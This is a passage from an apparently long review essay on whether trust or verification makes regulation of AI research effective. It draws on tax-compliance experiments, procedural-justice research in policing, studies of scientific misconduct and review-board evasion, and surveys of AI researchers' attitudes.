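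O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, does not think that more checking is always better. During two decades of audits and targets in British public services, polls mostly showed falling trust. She blames indicators that officials chose because they were easy to measure. Schools had a reason to pick easier examinations, and hospitals had a reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. An AI company whose licence depended on a fixed set of safety tests would have a similar reason to train its models to pass those tests.

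But polls that show falling trust are weak evidence against audits. O'Neill herself doubts that people really trust less than they used to, since most of those who tell pollsters they distrust institutions still drink the tap water and ask for hospital operations. Audits may also have uncovered real failings, in which case some loss of trust was deserved.

Other writers would design institutions on the assumption that some of the people in charge will abuse their power. *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan, 2000) quotes the philosopher David Hume's maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". People can follow this advice when designing checks without believing that most officials are knaves.

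John Braithwaite (1998) explains how this kind of suspicion could leave room for trust. He argues that more trust creates more opportunities to betray it, and proposes building distrust deeply into institutions so that people can trust each other in everyday life. For example, a laboratory might require two people to approve every transfer of a trained model. Since the requirement applies to everyone, no one has to take it as an accusation, and colleagues can be friendly without depending on each other's honesty. Inspections could work the same way, since they are less likely to create a "cops and robbers" climate if every laboratory gets them.

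However, Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators start with dialogue and trust, and move on to punishment when someone abuses that trust. Braithwaite therefore agrees with Tyler about how an inspector should first approach a laboratory, but he also wants safeguards in case the laboratory or the inspector turns out to be dishonest.

Checks are hardest to arrange for the people who make the rules, because nobody has authority over them. In *Guarding the guardians*, Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017) model rulers who want to promise to respect people's rights but would later be tempted to break that promise. In their model, sharing power makes the promise credible because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it. For the same reason, an AI regulator might be harder to corrupt if parliament, the courts and the government each controlled part of it.

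In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Union planned to sort uses of AI by risk, ban those with unacceptable risks and put conditions on others. The aim was to make people trust AI and therefore use it more. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford reviewed 71 academic articles on AI and trust and concluded that this was too simple. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, they found that the sources of trust differ so much between markets and sectors that uniform regulation is unlikely to produce trust. The subtitle of their paper mentions a "conflation of trustworthiness and acceptability of risk". The two differ because an official may consider a risk small enough to accept without having any reason to think the developer honest or competent.

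The three researchers also object that, under the proposal, developers would assess the risks of their own systems. They would rather involve the public, for instance by putting laypeople on the boards that assess risk, and they want safeguards to stop companies from gaining influence over the auditors. Laypeople would have trouble judging an experiment in AI research, but they could notice if a board always ruled in favour of the same company. Citizens can't easily refuse AI that governments use in public services, so widespread use wouldn't prove that they trust it.

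### Rules that fail although everyone obeys

A rule can also fail because it is badly designed, and neither trust nor enforcement will fix that. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how rules on the safety of AI products could fail in this way. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, models two companies. One develops a general-purpose AI model and decides how much to invest in its safety and performance. The other adapts the model for a particular market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes, and can invest more in both. The companies then share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

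In the simplest case, each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Performance works the same way, so we can ignore it here. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that, more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875 from safety.

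Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.45. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that its partner must reach 0.45 whatever happens. If the developer invests nothing in safety, it still receives half the revenue from 0.45 units, which is 0.225, and has no costs. That is better than 0.1875, so it stops investing. The downstream company raises its own contribution from 0.25 to 0.45 and still makes a small profit. The finished product is less safe than it was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

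Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists in a broad class of cases with similar costs, as long as the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, letting the companies bargain over their shares of the revenue didn't prevent the effect. A minimum that applied only to the developer never backfired.

Rules for both companies can do much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product a level of 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A simple promise between the companies can't achieve this, because either could save money by doing less once the other had invested, so each has to know that the regulator will hold the other to its part.

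Both companies in this model obey the rules and neither resents the regulator, yet a weak rule still makes the product less safe, so a failed rule is not by itself evidence of missing trust. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer points out that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. The model also deals with products, whereas dangerous research could do harm before a downstream company exists. The closest parallel would be a government that tested AI models only before release. Developers might then put less effort into safety during training because they expected the test to catch any problem, which would be a serious mistake if the training was the dangerous part.

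### Whom the checkers need to convince

People who put trust first can fairly reply to all these proposals that verification would only move the need for trust from the laboratory to the people who check it. An inspector's report is useless if nobody believes the inspector. Someone who knows about a secret project will stay silent unless they expect the regulator to act and to protect them. A court can't settle a dispute between a laboratory and a ministry if both sides think the judge is corrupt.

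O'Neill accepts much of this, even though she wants better evidence and better-placed trust. Auditors, examiners and police exist to prevent abuses of trust, but she asks whether they are trustworthy themselves. She thinks the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that at some point "we just have to trust". The philosopher Thomas Simpson goes further. He disagrees with economists who treat institutions as a substitute for trust, and argues that a culture of distrust undermines the rule of law.

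No set of checks can do without trust altogether, but the trust that remains may be much easier to justify. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) gives the example of Japanese villages that shared mountain forests between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. The villagers couldn't watch each other across such a large area, so they hired a few mounted "detectives" to look for people taking wood out of season. The detectives could have taken bribes, but they were few and worked in view of the village, so keeping them honest was much easier than keeping every household honest.

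In the mathematical model that Lie-Panis and his colleagues built, such an arrangement works under two conditions. Supporting the institution must be easy and visible enough that people do it for their reputations, and the institution must turn that support into incentives strong enough to change behaviour that reputation alone could not control. Aviation has several such layers. Supervisors check mechanics, airline safety departments check supervisors and national authorities check airlines, so each layer has fewer people to watch than the one below.

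AI research meets these conditions only in part. The number of inspectors could be small, but much of their work would have to be confidential and would be hard for outsiders to judge. When the evaluation group METR reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, for instance, it relied partly on examples the public could not see. Having several inspectorates check each other's findings would help, but only if they did not all depend on the same company for access.

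Institutions may also need some honesty to begin with. Lie-Panis describes them as levers that amplify whatever willingness to cooperate already exists, and cites the political scientist Robert Putnam's study of Italy's regional governments, which were created in 1970 with identical powers, procedures and budgets. Over the next two decades, northern regions such as Emilia-Romagna governed efficiently and with little corruption, while southern ones such as Calabria were slow and unresponsive. Social trust is one explanation. Wealth may be another, since Lie-Panis thinks cooperation depends on material security as well as social ties.

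A rule can work even if researchers don't trust the rule-maker. A researcher who distrusts the ministry may still rely on the courts to overturn a bad decision, and a company that distrusts the regulator may believe an auditor with a long record. Two rival states could send inspectors to each other's data centres, so that neither has to rely on the other's account of what is there.

Verification also requires less trust when several parties can collect the evidence independently. A large data centre uses so much electricity that several parties could each measure its consumption and compare results. For a small experiment, the only evidence may be what a colleague is willing to report, and a regulator whom nobody trusts with that information would probably never receive it.

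## Does trust make people obey rules?

Tyler predicts that trust makes people more likely to obey rules, even when the penalties are the same. Researchers have tested this mostly on taxpayers and in policing. In tax experiments, they can vary trust and penalties separately, though only in hypothetical scenarios. In policing, they have trained officers to treat people more fairly and then counted crimes.

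### Taxpayers in an imaginary country

In the largest of the tax experiments, *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (2019), Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues asked 14,509 students to imagine running a business and paying taxes in a fictitious country called Varosia. Varosia matched each student's own country in area and population, which made it easier to imagine without bringing in opinions about the real tax office.

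Each student read one of four descriptions, assigned at random. In the high-trust versions, citizens trusted the authorities, who were open about their work, gave free tax advice and cared what people thought. The low-trust versions described the opposite. In the high-power versions, the authorities had a large budget for fighting evasion, prosecuted tax crimes very effectively and imposed heavy fines. In the low-power versions, they were weak in all these respects.

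The students then answered questions on a nine-point scale. They rated how likely they would be to pay honestly, and whether they would do so out of duty (voluntary compliance) or out of fear (enforced compliance). They also read five short stories about opportunities to cheat. In one, a customer pays in cash and doesn't need an invoice, and the student says how likely they would be to leave the income off the tax return.

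The table gives the scores that the researchers' statistical model implies for a male student of average age.

| Measure | Weak, distrusted authority | Weak, trusted authority | Powerful, distrusted authority | Powerful, trusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended compliance | 4.86 | 6.29 | 6.50 | 7.56 |
| Voluntary compliance | 5.48 | 6.33 | 5.22 | 6.55 |
| Enforced compliance | 3.70 | 3.77 | 6.33 | 6.18 |
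| Intended evasion | 5.86 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 4.88 |

Trust made students more willing to pay in all 44 countries, and power did so in every country except Pakistan. Willingness to pay was slightly higher under a powerful authority that people distrusted (6.50) than under a weak one that they trusted (6.29). This is evidence against the strong version of the claim, that rules fail without trust, at least where the authority has real power to detect and punish.

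The motives largely matched the predictions of Kirchler and colleagues. Trust raised voluntary compliance and power raised enforced compliance. Power lowered voluntary compliance a little when trust was low (from 5.48 to 5.22) but raised it when trust was high (from 6.33 to 6.55). So strict enforcement by a distrusted authority may weaken people's sense of duty, as the "cops and robbers" idea suggests. But the effect was small and was statistically clear in only 13 of the countries.

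Trust and power together raised intended compliance by less than the sum of their separate effects. Trust alone raised it by 1.43 points and power alone by 1.64, a total of 3.07, but the two together raised it by only 2.70. Batrancea and colleagues had expected the opposite, partly because an earlier meta-analysis had found that punishment works better where trust is high. The shortfall was largest in countries such as Australia, Sweden and Switzerland, where people generally trust the authorities, and the researchers suggest that harsh enforcement there may provoke resistance. Another possible explanation is that students who already scored above 6 on a nine-point scale had less room to move up.

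Kirchler and colleagues expected trust to matter most where the authority is weak, as a regulator of AI research would be when experiments are small and hidden. Intended compliance followed that pattern, with trust adding 1.43 points under a weak authority and 1.06 under a strong one. But in the stories about cheating, trust reduced intended evasion less under a weak authority (0.56 points) than under a strong one (0.71). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether trust matters more when detection is unlikely.

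The stories are probably the better guide to behaviour, because promising to be honest in general is easier than turning down a particular chance to cheat. Raising trust when power was low reduced evasion about twice as much as raising power when trust was low, but both effects were modest. The effect of trust was only slightly larger than the 0.46-point difference between men and women. In 12 countries, trust had no clear effect on evasion. The full statistical model explained about 21 per cent of the variation in intended compliance but only 6 per cent of the variation in evasion.

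It is also unclear which part of the high-trust description persuaded the students. Some may have been willing to pay because they read that other citizens trusted the authorities and so expected everyone else to pay. Others may have liked the free advice.

The participants were also young, and most studied business or economics and had little experience of paying tax. *A self-employed taxpayer experimental study on trust, power, and tax compliance* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 2,786 self-employed taxpayers in eleven countries. Self-employed people often have chances to hide income, and in their answers, too, trust and power both increased intended compliance and reduced intended evasion. Trust worked through voluntary compliance and power through enforced compliance. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to explain the students' answers. But these taxpayers,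 too, only said what they would do in an imaginary situation, and nobody compared their answers with their tax returns.

### A strong link and a weak one

Researchers who study policing more often ask about laws that people have actually broken. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combines the results of 64 studies, most about the police and the rest about courts, prisons and tax offices. The studies covered 95 samples with more than 112,000 people and yielded 196 correlations. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together in exact proportion.

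People who thought an authority fair also tended to think it legitimate, with an average correlation of 0.47. Correlations with compliance were much weaker, at 0.14 for legitimacy and 0.10 for perceived fairness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so legitimacy accounted for about two per cent of the variation in compliance. That is less than the five per cent for perceived risk in the drug study that Tyler cites to show that punishment has a small effect, though the two figures come from different kinds of studies and are only roughly comparable.

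The averages also combine very different results. Walters and Bolger estimated that 85 to 97 per cent of the variation, depending on the link, reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. In the European Social Survey, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance was 0.17 in Ireland and Spain but slightly below zero in Ukraine. Such averages are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a new setting like an AI laboratory.

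Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones, doesn't seem to explain the main findings. A standard check found no sign of missing results in the full set. It did find signs of two missing results in a smaller set of seven samples that researchers had followed over time, and correcting for them lowered the correlation between legitimacy and compliance from 0.23 to 0.19.

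Even the corrected figure is higher than the 0.14 for all studies, which is encouraging for Tyler, because following people over time is a better method than asking them everything at once. In one of these samples, of 359 Australian tax offenders, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance was 0.22. But in the same kind of study, the correlation between fair treatment and compliance dropped to 0.06, and fairness had no detectable effect of its own once Walters and Bolger took legitimacy into account. If fair treatment does make people obey, it has to do so by changing what they think of the authority.

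Research on the earlier step, from fairness to legitimacy, has continued to grow. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (2023) covers 123 studies and 200,966 people. But that link was already the strong one, and a review of it cannot show whether legitimacy makes people obey.

### Which comes first?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in 2017 and again in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020). They accept that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they deny that anyone has shown these links are causal. Teaching officials to be fairer might therefore not reduce lawbreaking.

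Reverse causation could explain the correlations. Suppose an AI researcher breaks a limit on training runs and afterwards decides, perhaps to feel better about it, that the regulator is incompetent. In a survey, this researcher would count as someone who distrusts the regulator and breaks its rules, even though the distrust came after the violation. Many surveys are open to this problem because respondents report their current opinion of the police and their past offences, so the offences happened before researchers measured the opinions that supposedly caused them.

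Reverse causation can affect judgements of fairness too. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, point out that many survey respondents have had no contact with the authority they are judging and may call it fair because they already support it. Those who have had contact may fill gaps in their memory with their existing opinion of the police. Most AI researchers might never meet an inspector either, and could judge an AI regulator largely by their opinion of the government.

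Another explanation is confounding, where a third factor produces both trust and obedience. Nagin and Telep suggest that people with a larger stake in a conventional life may see the authorities as fairer and more legitimate. Such people also have more to lose by breaking the law. Discrimination against a neighbourhood could likewise make its residents see the police as less fair and less legitimate, regardless of how officers treat them individually.

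A correlation between trust and compliance can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one each employ 100 researchers. At the cautious company, 80 researchers trust the regulator, and 90 per cent of all staff obey its rules, whether they trust it or not. At the reckless company, only 20 trust the regulator, and 50 per cent of all staff obey, again regardless of trust. Across both companies, 82 of the 100 researchers who trust the regulator obey its rules, compared with 58 of the 100 who don't. Trust seems to raise compliance by 24 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the companies, so a campaign to increase trust in the regulator would not increase compliance.

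Following the same people over time can help with both problems. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith used seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young offenders in the United States, whose average age was 16. They separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, to test whether someone who came to see the police as fairer than they usually did would later see them as more legitimate. This rarely happened, and the reverse was also rare. Young people's views of police legitimacy depended mainly on their own earlier views. Most of the usual correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy disappeared after the researchers accounted for these earlier views and for lasting differences between people.

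Other studies have reached different conclusions. Walters and Bolger describe earlier work by Walters on young men with long records of delinquency. The men's belief in the legitimacy of the law at age 18 predicted how fair they thought it was at 19, but their view of its fairness did not predict their later belief in its legitimacy. This is consistent with reverse causation, in which believing the law is legitimate leads people to see it as fair.

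Researchers with the New Hampshire Youth Study, which followed a group of adolescents for several years, tested for reverse causation more directly. They asked nearly 400 of the participants to read about a police officer who refuses an adolescent a permit, and varied whether the officer listened first and whether the officer was impartial. The officer's conduct clearly affected how fair participants thought the officer was. Participants who already respected the police did not rate the officer as fairer, as would be expected if judgements of fairness merely reflected existing opinions. But participants who had reported more delinquency in two of the three earlier surveys did rate the officer as less fair, which gives some support to the idea that lawbreakers come to see the police as unfair. Earlier respect for the police did predict whether participants regarded the officer as legitimate.

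In his reply to the 2017 review, Tyler agreed that experiments in policing were scarce. But he pointed out that experiments in workplaces and courtrooms had supported the theory, and he thought this was enough to begin reforms. He also thought it unrealistic to expect one meeting with a police officer to change opinions formed over a lifetime. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith partly agree with him, since they think critics place too much faith in experiments. Most policing experiments take place at traffic stops, where officers read from a script.

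Nagin and Telep replied that they were objecting to more than a lack of experiments. They think people's opinions of the police come from history, culture, family and community, so a few polite encounters can't be expected to change them. Tyler had made a similar point about a single meeting, but it is a bigger problem for his theory than for theirs. If opinions are this hard to change, a government has no quick way to create the trust that Tyler thinks it needs.

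Experiments since then have given the theory some support. Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, analysed a Scottish field trial and several experiments with people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Most of the results fitted the theory. Fair treatment increased legitimacy. One aspect of legitimacy, a felt duty to obey, made people more likely to comply with the law, while another, a sense that the police shared their values, made them more willing to cooperate. But the field trial had serious execution problems, and online volunteers can only report what they would do.

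### When the police changed their behaviour

A better test is to change how officials actually behave and see whether people break fewer laws. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, an experiment in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. In each city they chose 40 high-crime streets and randomly assigned half of them to officers who had taken a 40-hour course on listening to people, being neutral, showing respect and making their good intentions clear. Officers on the other streets had half a day of training in ordinary tactics. The experiment lasted nine months in each city.

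The training changed the officers' behaviour. Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and found that the trained officers were fairer and were disrespectful much less often. The trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Crime incidents on their streets fell by 14 per cent relative to the other streets.

In the survey, residents of the streets with trained officers were less likely than those on the other streets to think that the police harassed residents or used too much force, but they didn't see the police as significantly fairer overall or more legitimate. Crime fell without the change in belief that is supposed to connect fair treatment to obedience, and Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support Tyler's model as a whole. Tyler cites a similar trial as a case in which crime fell and legitimacy rose.

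According to Walters and Bolger, an earlier review by Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, published in 2013, had similar results. Police programmes built around fair dialogue improved a combined measure of compliance and cooperation but did not change beliefs about police legitimacy. Perhaps people complied because courteous officers provoke fewer confrontations, rather than because they trusted the police more.

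The trial may also have missed a real change in opinion. Untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the same streets, and trained officers supplied only about half of the police time there. In Houston, the pandemic forced the researchers to do the second survey by telephone instead of in person, and they reached far fewer people.

The fall in crime isn't certain either. Calls from the public about crime did not fall significantly, and the difference in recorded incidents was no longer significant in the six months after the experiment. Fewer arrests could also have lowered the number of recorded incidents, even if people broke the law just as often. However, Weisburd and colleagues note that the reduction in recorded incidents was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group.

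### From taxpayers to AI researchers

The cash payment in the Varosia stories is probably the closest of these cases to a small, forbidden AI experiment, because the authority would have trouble detecting either one. Trust made cheating only slightly less likely there. Even with a tax office that was both trusted and powerful, the model's score for intended evasion was 4.88 for men and about 4.4 for women, not far below the middle of the scale. A small increase in the average researcher's willingness to obey helps an AI regulator much less than the same increase among taxpayers helps a tax office, and it may not extend to the few researchers most likely to do a dangerous experiment.

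The trustworthy officials of Varosia were open and helpful, but the descriptions didn't mention whether they wrote sensible tax rules. The police training also dealt with how officers treat people. So these experiments did not vary how well an authority understands what it regulates. AI researchers are unusually well placed to judge that understanding because they are experts.

In some ways, trust could matter more for AI research than for ordinary crime. Nagin and Telep doubt that fair policing reduces theft and violence, since people already regard laws against these crimes as legitimate, whatever they think of the police. Limits on computing power lack that established legitimacy, so researchers' willingness to obey them could depend more on their opinion of whoever set them. Because there are few leading laboratories, their staff might also deal with the same inspectors repeatedly, which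 would give fair treatment a better chance of changing opinions than it had in Houston, where a resident might see a trained officer one day and an untrained one the next.

The Varosia students and the self-employed taxpayers also made their decisions alone. In a company, executives decide whether to start a large training run, so a researcher's respect for the regulator may not affect that decision, though it could affect whether the researcher reports a violation. Pósch found that willingness to cooperate depended more on shared values than on a duty to obey, so a regulator that needs informants may have to persuade researchers that it cares about the same things they do.

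Distrust could also make people leave a country rather than break its rules, and these studies would miss that effect. A student who disliked the tax office in Varosia could choose to pay or cheat, but the questions didn't offer the option of moving the business abroad. AI researchers can take a job in a country with looser rules and legally continue the same work. If distrust mainly makes people leave, the researchers who remain could all obey the rules while the dangerous work continues elsewhere.

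## Does distrust make researchers evade rules?

Evidence about scientists is more relevant to AI researchers than evidence about taxpayers or young offenders. Like AI researchers, scientists know things their overseers don't, work mostly unsupervised, and can help their careers by breaking a rule. American surveys have found that scientists who feel unfairly treated admit to more misconduct. It is less clear whether feeling unfairly treated causes the misconduct, or whether an unfair regulator matters as much as an unfair employer.

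### Unfair treatment and misconduct

Martinson and colleagues (2006) produced the most direct evidence in *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors*. They looked at whether scientists thought they were fairly rewarded for their work and whether they thought decisions followed fair procedures. Scientists who saw either kind of unfairness reported more misbehaviour of their own.

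The answers came from a 2002 survey of people funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research. According to *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007), which draws on the same survey, 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists replied, for adjusted response rates of 43 and 52 per cent.

In 2006 and 2007, Martinson's group mailed a new survey to 5,000 randomly chosen biomedical and social scientists at 50 leading American universities, this time asking about exemplary conduct as well as misconduct. Martinson and colleagues (2010) report in *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* that people who thought their workplace was fair described more exemplary behaviour and less misbehaviour. Scientists who were overcommitted to their work and felt unfairly treated reported more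 misbehaviour. That combination may be common in AI companies, if their staff work long hours on something they consider historic.

The questionnaires were anonymous. *Supplemental sampling frame data as a means of assessing response bias*, a presentation on what appears to be the same survey, explains that people sent back a separate numbered postcard when they had finished, so the researchers could see who had answered. The researchers received 1,402 postcards, or 28 per cent of the 5,000. Economists, anthropologists and staff of private universities were less likely to return one. The researchers found less bias than they had feared, but they could compare people only on public facts such as rank and department, so they could not check whether scientists with something to hide were less likely to respond.

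The 2010 study started from the idea that scientists' conduct depends on how their departments, universities and regulators treat them, but its main finding is about the workplace. An AI researcher who resents a manager for passing them over for promotion could hide a shortcut from a safety board, even if the board is perfectly fair. If most of the effect comes from employers, a government that wants honest researchers should worry about how AI companies treat their staff, and respectful treatment by regulators would achieve less than Tyler's theory suggests.

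An association like this can also be real without explaining much of the misconduct. Suppose 100 scientists feel unfairly treated and 200 do not, and that 15 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second break a rule. That makes 15 violators in the first group and 20 in the second, or 35 in total. If unfairness caused the whole difference in rates, a reform that removed the unfairness would reduce the number of violators to 30, leaving most of them for regulators to find.

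### The IRB paradox

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most university research on human subjects before it starts. These boards were the model for some early proposals to screen AI research, and scientists often complain about them. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005), in *The IRB paradox*, argue that an overzealous board can leave people less protected. An investigator who thinks the board has been unjust may decide to deceive it, and boards rarely detect deception. The stricter board then knows less about the actual research than a more relaxed one would.

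Patricia Keith-Spiegel, a research ethicist, and Gerald Koocher, a psychologist, base this on organisational justice theory, which predicts that people commit more misconduct when they see a system as arbitrary or biased. Baum's warning about AI researchers is similar, but Keith-Spiegel and Koocher had some cases to draw on. Researchers told them about concealing parts of a study, describing it misleadingly or never asking for approval. One turned to deception only after losing two appeals.

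The cases show that such evasion happens, but not how often. As Koocher explains in *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), the two researchers sent out more than 1,000 questionnaires about review boards, and between 400 and 600 people answered. Some respondents then phoned to tell their stories, and those with a grievance were presumably the most likely to call. The accounts leave out scientists who despised their board but obeyed it anyway, because they had no story to tell. Estimating how often distrust leads to evasion would require counting them too.

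Most of the stories came from social and behavioural scientists. In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), Keith-Spiegel says she would expect fewer extreme cases in biomedical research, where the risk to participants and the chance of discovery may both be greater. If she is right, researchers are most willing to evade a review board when they think their work is harmless. AI researchers who consider catastrophe far-fetched would think most of the restricted work is harmless.

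Keith-Spiegel and Koocher also tested part of their theory by having social and behavioural scientists read a short fictional story about an investigator whose proposal a review board had turned down. Versions of the story differed in how fairly the board behaved and what kind of misconduct followed. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the two researchers predicted that readers would have more sympathy for a dishonest investigator, and take the dishonesty less seriously, if the board had first treated the investigator unjustly. Keith-Spiegel reports that readers who thought the board had been unfair were much more sympathetic, although they still disagreed with what the investigator did.

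This was an experiment, so the readers' own past misconduct can't explain the difference between the versions. But it measured what people excuse, and excusing a fictional colleague is much easier than risking one's own career. The finding is probably more useful for explaining who reports violations. A researcher who feels sorry for a colleague may say nothing, and scientists are already inclined to overlook misconduct. In *Perceptions and Predictors of Questionable Research Practices in the Biological Sciences*, 429 biology faculty at 107 universities estimated how likely they were to act like the person in various scenarios. Overlooking a collaborator's overbilling for clinical work was one of the likeliest, at 15 per cent on average. An AI regulator that relied on insiders could lose much of its information if they stayed silent, even if only a few people broke the rules themselves.

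Keith-Spiegel thinks most of the remedy would take little effort. One colleague's board announced rejections with a form letter and a cross in a box marked "Disapproved". She wants boards to explain their decisions in writing, which might also expose their own biases, and to let rejected researchers argue their case in person. She says being heard helps even if the board still says no. In a survey she and Koocher conducted, federally funded researchers ranked fair treatment first among the qualities they wanted in a board, and protecting participants seventh.

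A polite board still needs to be competent, however. Keith-Spiegel thinks the greatest danger comes from a board that is harsh, arrogant and apparently incompetent. Koocher describes a study in which he wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents whether they ever worried about dying. A doctor on the board objected and other members began to have doubts, though researchers had already asked hundreds of young people the question without reported harm. The board gave way when Koocher's team pointed this out. Koocher suggests that boards vote instead of seeking consensus, so that one insistent member can't block a study, and that they help investigators make risky studies acceptable.

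An AI review board could do something similar by suggesting a smaller training run or better isolation from the internet. Some research may be too dangerous to make safe this way, and a board that gets used to helping researchers could find it hard to refuse them. Koocher himself describes lax boards that approve studies because they know everyone involved. Neither he nor Keith-Spiegel cites a trial in which friendlier review reduced deception.

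### Other explanations for the same answers

Reverse causation is a particular problem with scientists, because they are good at justifying what they have already done. The callers who told Koocher that their boards were unjust may have been sincere but wrong about whether their distrust came before their evasion. Martinson's surveys can't settle the order either, because respondents reported their treatment and their misconduct at the same time.

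Scientists who feel wronged may also be more candid about breaking rules. In the 2002 survey, early-career scientists who had received training in research ethics reported more problematic behaviour in handling data than those who had not. The training may have been harmful, but it seems at least as likely that it taught them to recognise things they would otherwise have forgotten or thought normal. Resentment could similarly increase reporting if people who feel no loyalty to an institution are less embarrassed to admit breaking its rules.

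Many people don't like answering questions about their own dubious practices. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, asked American academic psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used any of ten such practices and, if so, whether they thought this was defensible. Of 5,964 psychologists, 2,155 responded, and a third of those who began the survey did not finish it.

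Money is another possible cause of both distrust and misconduct. After one of Koocher's talks, a review board administrator told him that she felt for investigators at her institution who might have to lay off dozens of people if their funding stopped. Such an investigator may well think the board slow and unreasonable, but would be tempted to cut corners under any board. *Institutions' expectations for researchers' self-funding, federal grant holding, and private industry involvement*, another paper based on the 2006–07 survey of faculty, makes the related point that scientists who depend on short-term public grants also have interests to protect, though people tend to worry about industry money.

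Competition seems to affect some people more than others. *Ethical Orientation and Research Misconduct Among Business Researchers* (Fink, Gartner and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,031 business scholars about milder misconduct, such as reporting only some of their results. Those who judged actions strongly by principle were less prone to it, however competitive their workplace. Scholars who judged actions by their consequences were more prone to it, and the link was stronger in competitive workplaces. Fink and colleagues had expected this group to behave better too, because they would think about getting caught.

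An AI researcher might evade a rule while having nothing against the regulator. They might believe that an unauthorised experiment will make models safer, or that a competitor will do it next month anyway. Fair procedure would not address either belief. Convincing enforcement might address the second, since the competitor would have to obey the rule too.

Some violations are unintentional. *Researchers on research integrity*, a survey of more than 44,000 respondents, found that 32 per cent of American and 41 per cent of European researchers did not know whether their organisation had a written policy on research integrity. Distrust was also common, with 22 per cent of the Americans and 29 per cent of the Europeans having little or no confidence in their organisation's effectiveness at maintaining proper standards. The researchers had more confidence in themselves. This self-confidence could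 be a bigger obstacle for a regulator than hostility, because someone who trusts their own judgement most will be tempted to make an exception whenever they feel sure the work is safe.

One finding from the 2002 survey does suggest that personal relationships affect conduct. Early-career scientists were less likely to report problematic behaviour of their own if their mentors had guided them on ethics and research or supported them personally, and more likely to if their mentors had advised them on finances and professional survival. This is only another correlation, and conscientious students may choose conscientious mentors. But if mentors do have this much influence, the effect of a new rule on AI research would depend heavily on what senior researchers say about it in private.

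### Whom AI researchers trust

Surveys of AI researchers have measured attitudes more than conduct. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Industry researchers and highly cited ones were less likely to respond, so the survey underrepresents the people most likely to work on the largest models.

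Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The comparison figures come from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

| Organisation | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |

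Researchers gave the highest scores, above 2, to non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies. They gave relatively low scores to the US and Chinese governments. So in 2019 AI researchers preferred scientific and international bodies to national governments and especially to armies, but they were not hostile to all outside authority. A licensing system run by a defence ministry might alienate the researchers it was meant to control, even if it pleased the American public.

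A majority, 59 per cent, also agreed that machine-learning institutions should practise pre-publication review. This support is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues defined such review as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. The definition gave nobody the power to forbid publication, and institutions would be reviewing their own work. Most respondents also favoured openness in general, and 84 per cent thought researchers must always share at least a high-level description of their methods. Keeping a method for training dangerous models secret would violate that norm. Only 22 per cent thought researchers must always share the trained model, so a rule against releasing model files would probably have met less resistance.

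These answers are seven years old. In a more recent and much larger survey from University College London (UCL), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024, well before the disputes of 2026. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

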